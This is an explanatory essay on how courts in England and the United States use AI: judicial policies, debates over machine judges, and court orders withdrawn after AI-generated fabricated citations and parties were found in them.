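Suppose a summary had included the nine boxes and the 417 documents but reduced the taxpayers' answer to a general complaint that the search was incomplete. Every sentence in it would be true, and a judge who checked only for false statements would approve it. That judge might then refuse the request after honestly weighing both sides, and would regard the decision as entirely their own.

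Nothing suggests that this happened in *Evans*, where McNall discussed the missing documents himself. But applying the *Medpro* standard would probably not reveal such an omission, because the decision shows only how the judge reasoned from the facts it mentions, and a reader cannot tell which facts had already been left out. The losing side is more likely to notice, since it knows what it argued, and it can then ask for permission to appeal.

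The obvious remedy is the duty to read the underlying documents, which the judiciary added two months later. It probably works best when the judge reads the documents before the summary, although this saves less time. A judge who starts with the summary may look in the documents for what it led them to expect. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *Loomis* warned of similar anchoring from risk scores. Another remedy would be to send the summary to both sides before deciding, as Loomis was given a copy of his COMPAS assessment. McNall's decision does not record that the parties in *Evans* had a chance to see the summary.

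### The position statement of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published a broader policy, its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Birss issued it as lead judge for AI, a post he had held since 2023. The statement leaves the guidance in force and is meant mainly for the senior judges and officials who decide which tools the courts adopt. Its approach is "cautious but positive", with AI adopted "to support but not replace judicial decision-making".

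The statement distinguishes between supporting a decision and making one in more detail than the guidance did. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. Among permitted uses, the judiciary has piloted summarising, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, administrative work, building chronologies and analysing documents. The pilots' tests included how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed, according to a passage quoted by Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*.

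The main safeguards are:

- the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work;
- judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have web access switched off;
- a steering group under the lead AI judge must assess the legal, ethical, security and other risks before any new product or use goes ahead;
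- the Judicial College provides training, and the judiciary will revise its approach as pilots and daily use bring new risks to light.

The public version of ChatGPT that Birss used in 2023 would not meet these conditions. The rule on approved tools is also hard to reconcile with the guidance, which still explains how to use public chatbots safely.

Two of the pilot uses, building chronologies and analysing documents, come close to deciding part of the case. Building a chronology means choosing which events matter, which in a disputed case is part of assessing the evidence. Document analysis could mean anything from sorting files by date to identifying which letter undermines a witness. The requirement to verify every output helps with both, provided the judge looks for omissions as well as errors.

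There is little outside evidence on how well this works. The Nuffield Foundation found that the justice system was introducing AI faster than anyone was producing independent evidence of its effects on the people involved. It also noted that judges' informal use of AI falls outside any pilot.

### Should machines decide small cases?

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, until the end of October 2026, expected machines to go well beyond a supporting role. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, a speech at the Old Bailey in February, Vos (2026) put the number of disputes at some 15 million a year. He expected many more claims, because anyone can now use a chatbot to turn a mass of documents into an arguable case for free. The courts cannot spend as much on a dispute over £50 as on one over millions, and he thought most people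 would accept a rougher answer to a small dispute if it came quickly. His example was eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year and promises to do so within 48 hours.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture to Scottish judges in April, Vos (2026) predicted that machines would at first decide routine cases only if the parties agreed, but that acceptance of machine decisions would "rapidly become automatic" once people saw how much time and money they saved. He cited a proposal from a French group, Le Club des Juristes, to consider algorithms for personal injury compensation. He regarded such awards as largely mechanical once a machine has access to every relevant recent decision. In August he told an audience in Sydney that litigants may choose to have a case decided "in minutes by a machine at little or no cost", as IBTimes UK reported in *The AI Judge Is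 Coming* (2026). In the same lecture he told lawyers that they had "no choice" but to adopt AI, according to Neilson (2026) in *'Work with the grain'*.

Vos would keep human judges for final decisions about people's basic rights and for developing the law. In the Old Bailey speech, he described having a human decide the final outcome as a fundamental right, at least for anyone who has not accepted another method in advance. He said people should give up that right only with fully informed consent and after a public debate and new legislation. He also doubted whether a machine could count as the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees.

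The weak point is consent, because a person who can have a free answer today, or a human judge after a long wait, may choose the machine only because the courts are slow. If acceptance becomes automatic, as Vos predicted, it is unlikely to remain fully informed. He raised the possibility of appeals from a machine to a human judge, but acknowledged that it would be difficult to decide where to draw the lines. Few people would pay to appeal a £50 dispute anyway. The eBay comparison helps him only a little, because buyers who accept a company's quick ruling on a parcel have not agreed to let a machine make a binding judgment against them.

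Birss's statement adopts a compromise in which the judge decides with help from AI. Vos raised the same objection to this that Gutiérrez had made in Colombia, that checking the output takes up the time the tool was meant to save. This is a serious problem for a policy that requires judges to verify every output. The compromise makes most sense for tasks where checking is much quicker than doing the work, such as confirming that a transcript matches a recording at a disputed point.

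Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, rejected machine judges in the *Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he accepted that AI can help judges get through vast amounts of material, for example in complex fraud cases. But he argued that it lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", and that impressions and moral and emotional responses are an important part of judging. He therefore said judges should check AI material for nuance and context as well as accuracy. He doubted the gains would be as large as ministers hope and wanted courts to be open about any use of AI, which the guidance does not require of individual judges.

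Empathy matters a great deal when a judge sentences someone or decides where a child will live, but less in calculating compensation from a table of past awards. Sumption's argument is therefore weakest for the cases Vos had in mind. McNall drew a similar distinction in *Evans*, where one reason he gave for using AI was that nobody's honesty was in question.

Sumption's other argument was that people accept a decision against them less readily if it seems to come from a machine. Vos agreed that confidence in the system matters as much as the result, but he thought younger people were less hostile to machine decisions than older lawyers assume. A voluntary trial could help to settle this factual disagreement. Researchers would need to ask the people who lost, since almost anyone will accept a quick decision in their favour.

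Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has raised the more practical concern that judges need training to supervise AI. The Judicial College already offers sessions and written guidance, but a general warning about hallucinations is only a start. Judges could learn more by running an AI tool on a file they have already read closely and checking what the tool left out. They would also need to keep reading whole files regularly, or they might lose the ability to notice such gaps.

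Birss succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls at the beginning of November 2026. He was due to give a lecture called *AI and Legal Reasoning* at the University of Glasgow on 20 November, according to Scottish Legal News' *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*. He now leads civil justice under a policy he issued himself, which rules out machine decisions even in the smallest cases. Vos's plan would therefore need a change in that policy as well as the new legislation Vos called for.

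## Court orders containing fabricated AI text, and what followed

The English policy depends on judges checking AI output. On 23 July 2025, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings that nobody had checked properly. The cases were unrelated, and both judges later admitted that their staff had used generative AI.

### The Mississippi restraining order

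Mississippi's House Bill 1193, passed in April 2025, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. It also targets a list of "divisive concepts" about race, sex and related subjects. A school that keeps breaking the law can lose state funding. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued, arguing that the law was vague and violated free speech. On 20 July Wingate blocked it with a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

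Much of the order was false. According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, it contained:

- 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and two officials listed as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them;
- four phrases supposedly from the law, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", that do not appear in it;
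- a claim, with no evidence, that the law had already led three colleges or universities to cancel DEI programmes;
- sworn declarations from four people who, an appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist".

Some of the invented plaintiffs were real organisations, such as the Mississippi Library Association, which made the list look plausible.

A court grants this kind of order only if the people asking for it are likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. Cancelled programmes and sworn statements are evidence of such harm. Whether a law is too vague depends on its exact words. The invented material was therefore part of the case for blocking the law.

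The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day Wingate's office removed the order from the court's public docket. It posted a corrected version stamped 20 July, although Wingate had signed it on the 22nd. The state asked him to explain the errors and to restore the original alongside the new version. He refused on 1 August, blaming "clerical errors" and adding, "No further explanation is warranted," as reported in the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He relied on a rule that lets federal judges correct clerical mistakes, and noted that neither side had asked him to lift or change the order.

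The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month, Robinson reports, but it stayed in the order.

### What Wingate told the Senate

Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025 about their use of AI. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and had entered nothing confidential. He said that drafts in his chambers normally went through several reviews, but this one was docketed by mistake without them. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

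This is a plausible account of the first order, but it does not explain the second. His chambers issued the second order after the state had listed specific errors, and it still contained an invented case. Somebody probably fixed what the state had complained about and did not check the rest. Wingate wrote his letter about three months after Mississippi Today had questioned the *Cousins* citation, but he did not mention it.

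The judge also did not say whether he had read the draft before it went out under his name. If he had, he failed to notice 11 plaintiffs who were not in his case. Otherwise, a clerk and a chatbot wrote the reasons for blocking a state law, and he decided at most the outcome.

Wingate said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm some information, as opposed to errors in "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits". That distinction is hard to accept, because the information included the wording of the law and the evidence of harm. He defended removing the original order by saying that people, including litigants without lawyers, might cite it in later cases. That was a reasonable worry, but the state had asked him to restore it as a superseded order, and a clear label would have addressed the risk.

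Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule would have caught *Cousins*, because staff could not have found the case to print. It would not catch an invented witness, which a reviewer can find only by comparing the draft with the filings. Wingate also disclosed that his chambers' citation-checking software contains AI, so automation bias can affect the checking as well as the drafting. He said that his clerks verify the software's work.

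### Neals's opinion and the federal guidance

Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company in an opinion that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed fake quotations to them. He told the committee that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. His chambers already prohibited this, but he had given staff the rule only orally.

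Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Law clerks and interns may not use AI when drafting opinions or orders, and drafts go through several levels of review. Wingate's new rules contain no such ban. A ban is easier to explain, but Neals's intern had already broken one, and it is hard to tell from a well-written draft whether someone has done so again. The reviews are probably the more useful part of both judges' reforms, because a reviewer who looks up every case will find a false one however it got there.

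The federal courts had issued interim guidance to all judges and their staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. In a letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal judiciary, said that a task force of judges, administrators and technology staff had written it. The guidance advises them to:

- avoid delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI;
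- take extreme care when using AI on novel legal questions;
- review and independently verify everything AI produces;
- consider whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom.

It also reminds users, and anyone who approves their use of AI, that they are accountable for the resulting work, much as the English guidance makes judges personally responsible. It encourages each court to consider defining which tasks its staff may use AI for.

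All of this is temporary advice while the task force develops permanent policy. Proper verification would have prevented both withdrawn rulings. The advice on disclosure is much weaker, because a judge can consider disclosure and decide against it. Wingate declined to explain his errors the day after the guidance went out, and the public learned about Perplexity only because a senator asked. Grassley praised both judges for admitting their mistakes but called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies.

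### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

In August 2025 Wingate granted a preliminary injunction to block parts of the law until a final ruling. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Jackson Federation of Teachers, et al. vs. Lynn Fitch, et al* (2025) that, "upon proof", he found the law at odds with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi’s Ban on Diversity Programs in Public Schools Will Remain Blocked* reports that he called the law "unconstitutionally vague" and thought it would discourage academic debate. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi.

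On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a three-judge panel vacated (cancelled) the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case to a different judge. In an opinion that Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (quoted in Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

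The fabricated text appeared in the restraining order and its replacement, but the panel vacated a later order, the injunction. The majority also faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent. The decision therefore does not clearly establish that fabricated text in one order invalidates the next.

Appeals courts rarely take a case away from a judge. The Fifth Circuit has used two tests for doing so in earlier decisions. Under the stricter one, the court considers whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views or findings the appeals court has rejected, and whether a new judge is advisable to preserve the appearance of justice. It then weighs the benefit of reassignment against the work a new judge would have to repeat. The more lenient test is whether the judge's role in the case might lead an objective observer to question their impartiality.

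Arrington reports that the panel applied both tests and found both met. It criticized Wingate for making findings based on facts that did not exist and for describing the problem as clerical when the state raised it. On impartiality, Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had ignored and manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda".

The hallucinations are not enough to support the accusation that Wingate had a policy agenda. A chatbot can invent evidence for whichever side a draft favours, so the inventions show that his chambers were careless but are poor evidence that he was biased. His conduct afterwards is a better reason to assign the case to a new judge. He removed the faulty order from public view and refused to explain it, and an observer could fairly wonder whether he would be open about the next mistake. Smith wrote that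 the panel was "lucky" to be able to read the original, which it could do only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which vacates the injunction, returns the case to the district court and orders the reassignment. In a three-sentence concurrence, she added that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. All three judges therefore agreed to take the case away from Wingate, but only two endorsed the harsh description of his conduct.

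The panel left the new judge to decide whether the law is constitutional, and gave ten pages of instructions on how to read it. According to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), the panel said that the law does not apply to scholarly work or student groups, and that the plaintiffs were wrong to fear a ban on discussing Martin Luther King Jr. or the Ku Klux Klan. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers said they had several weeks to ask for a rehearing. The law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed, or after the court refused a request.

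The panel did not sanction Wingate. Lawyers who file invented cases can face fines and disciplinary action. In an opinion about such a filing, the Fifth Circuit recalled *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which an AI-generated brief cited seven nonexistent cases and listed a Fifth Circuit judge on the panel for one of them. The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers $5,000. The plaintiffs in the Mississippi case had not used the chatbot, but they lost their injunction and must now argue before a new judge. They might have lost the injunction anyway, given the majority's view of the law.

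### Did AI decide to block the law?

The appeals court had told the lawyers in advance to prepare to argue about a new judge. At the hearing on 31 August 2026, Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether he thought the use of false AI material was serious. McDuff said it was, "but it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

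Some evidence supports McDuff's view. Wingate reached the same result a month later in a separate 22-page order, and gave legal reasons that did not depend on the invented witnesses. Nobody has suggested that the clerk asked Perplexity who should win.

However, a chatbot can affect a decision without recommending one. Suppose a judge is inclined to block a law but doubts that anyone has been harmed yet. A draft that reports three cancelled programmes and cites four sworn witnesses would remove that doubt. The judge would still make the decision, but partly on evidence that did not exist. The later injunction does not rule this out, because a judge who has already blocked a law may be inclined to keep blocking it.

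Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeals judges asked whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That standard is much harder to meet than the one in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court accepted the sentencing judge's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Wingate gave similar assurances, though only after the state had found the errors. According to the ABA Journal, on 1 August 2025 he treated the correction as leaving the substance of the ruling unchanged. In October he told Grassley that the errors were not in his core reasoning.

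The different treatment is partly justified. A COMPAS score was at least a real assessment of the defendant, and he had a copy at sentencing. Nobody can weigh declarations from people who may not exist, and the parties in Mississippi had no chance to challenge those declarations before Wingate ruled.

### A lawyer's draft in Georgia

A judge can also sign fabricated text without using AI or knowing that anyone else has. American trial judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the order, then sign it if they agree. This appears to have happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case that the Georgia Court of Appeals decided in June 2025.

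A wife asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The court refused, and its order relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had reportedly prepared the order. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, the same lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals judges vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. They suspected generative AI because of the pattern of errors, but nobody had confirmed it.

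Looking up the two cases would have been enough to prevent this. The Georgia judge had more reason to check than a judge reviewing a clerk's draft, because someone paid to win the case wrote this one. Chambers rules like Neals's would not have helped, because they apply to the judge's own staff. A duty on judges to disclose their use of AI would not have helped either, since the trial judge may not have used any.

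The Georgia order also shows how much courts depend on the losing side to find such errors. In Mississippi, state lawyers compared the restraining order with the file within two days. The wife in Georgia had to appeal, and a litigant without a lawyer might never have discovered that the cases did not exist.

### Can a litigant sue a judge who let AI decide?

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court, alleging that the judge had "relied wholly" on AI to issue a ruling. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit in August 2026 because the state judge had judicial immunity. The court never tested the allegation and made no finding that the state judge used AI.

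Judicial immunity protects judges from being sued for damages over their rulings, even if they acted wrongly or maliciously. It exists so that they can decide cases without fear of lawsuits from the losers. The two exceptions are acts that are not judicial in nature and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction, meaning that the judge had no legal power over the matter.

The plaintiff argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegated the whole decision to AI had acted without jurisdiction. Navarro rejected the first argument because courts decide whether an act is judicial by looking at the type of act and its setting. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before the judge who issued it, and nobody claimed that the events had taken place outside chambers. On the second argument, the plaintiff had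 cited no authority showing that delegating a decision to AI removes a judge's jurisdiction.

Under this reasoning, a judge's immunity does not depend on how the judge produced the ruling. A judge who copied an order from a chatbot without reading it would have the same protection as one who spent a month writing it. This is consistent with the purpose of immunity, since otherwise almost any disappointed litigant could allege that a judge had used AI and demand to see the drafts.

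Navarro did not hold that a judge may let AI decide a case. Colombia's Constitutional Court has said that a decision AI makes without the judge's own assessment is invalid, and an American appeals court could still find a particular order invalid on the same ground. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing in Reason, listed the remaining remedies: an appeal to a higher state court, a petition for an order directing the judge to act, and a complaint to the state's judicial disciplinary body.

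A litigant needs evidence to use these remedies. Fabricated cases are easy to prove because anyone can search for them. But an accurate order written entirely by AI would look much like any other, and an appeals court normally sees the order and the case file, not the drafts or chat history. A disciplinary body, though, can question the judge. Wingate refused to explain his restraining order to the parties in August 2025, but when a senator asked him in October, he answered in about two weeks.
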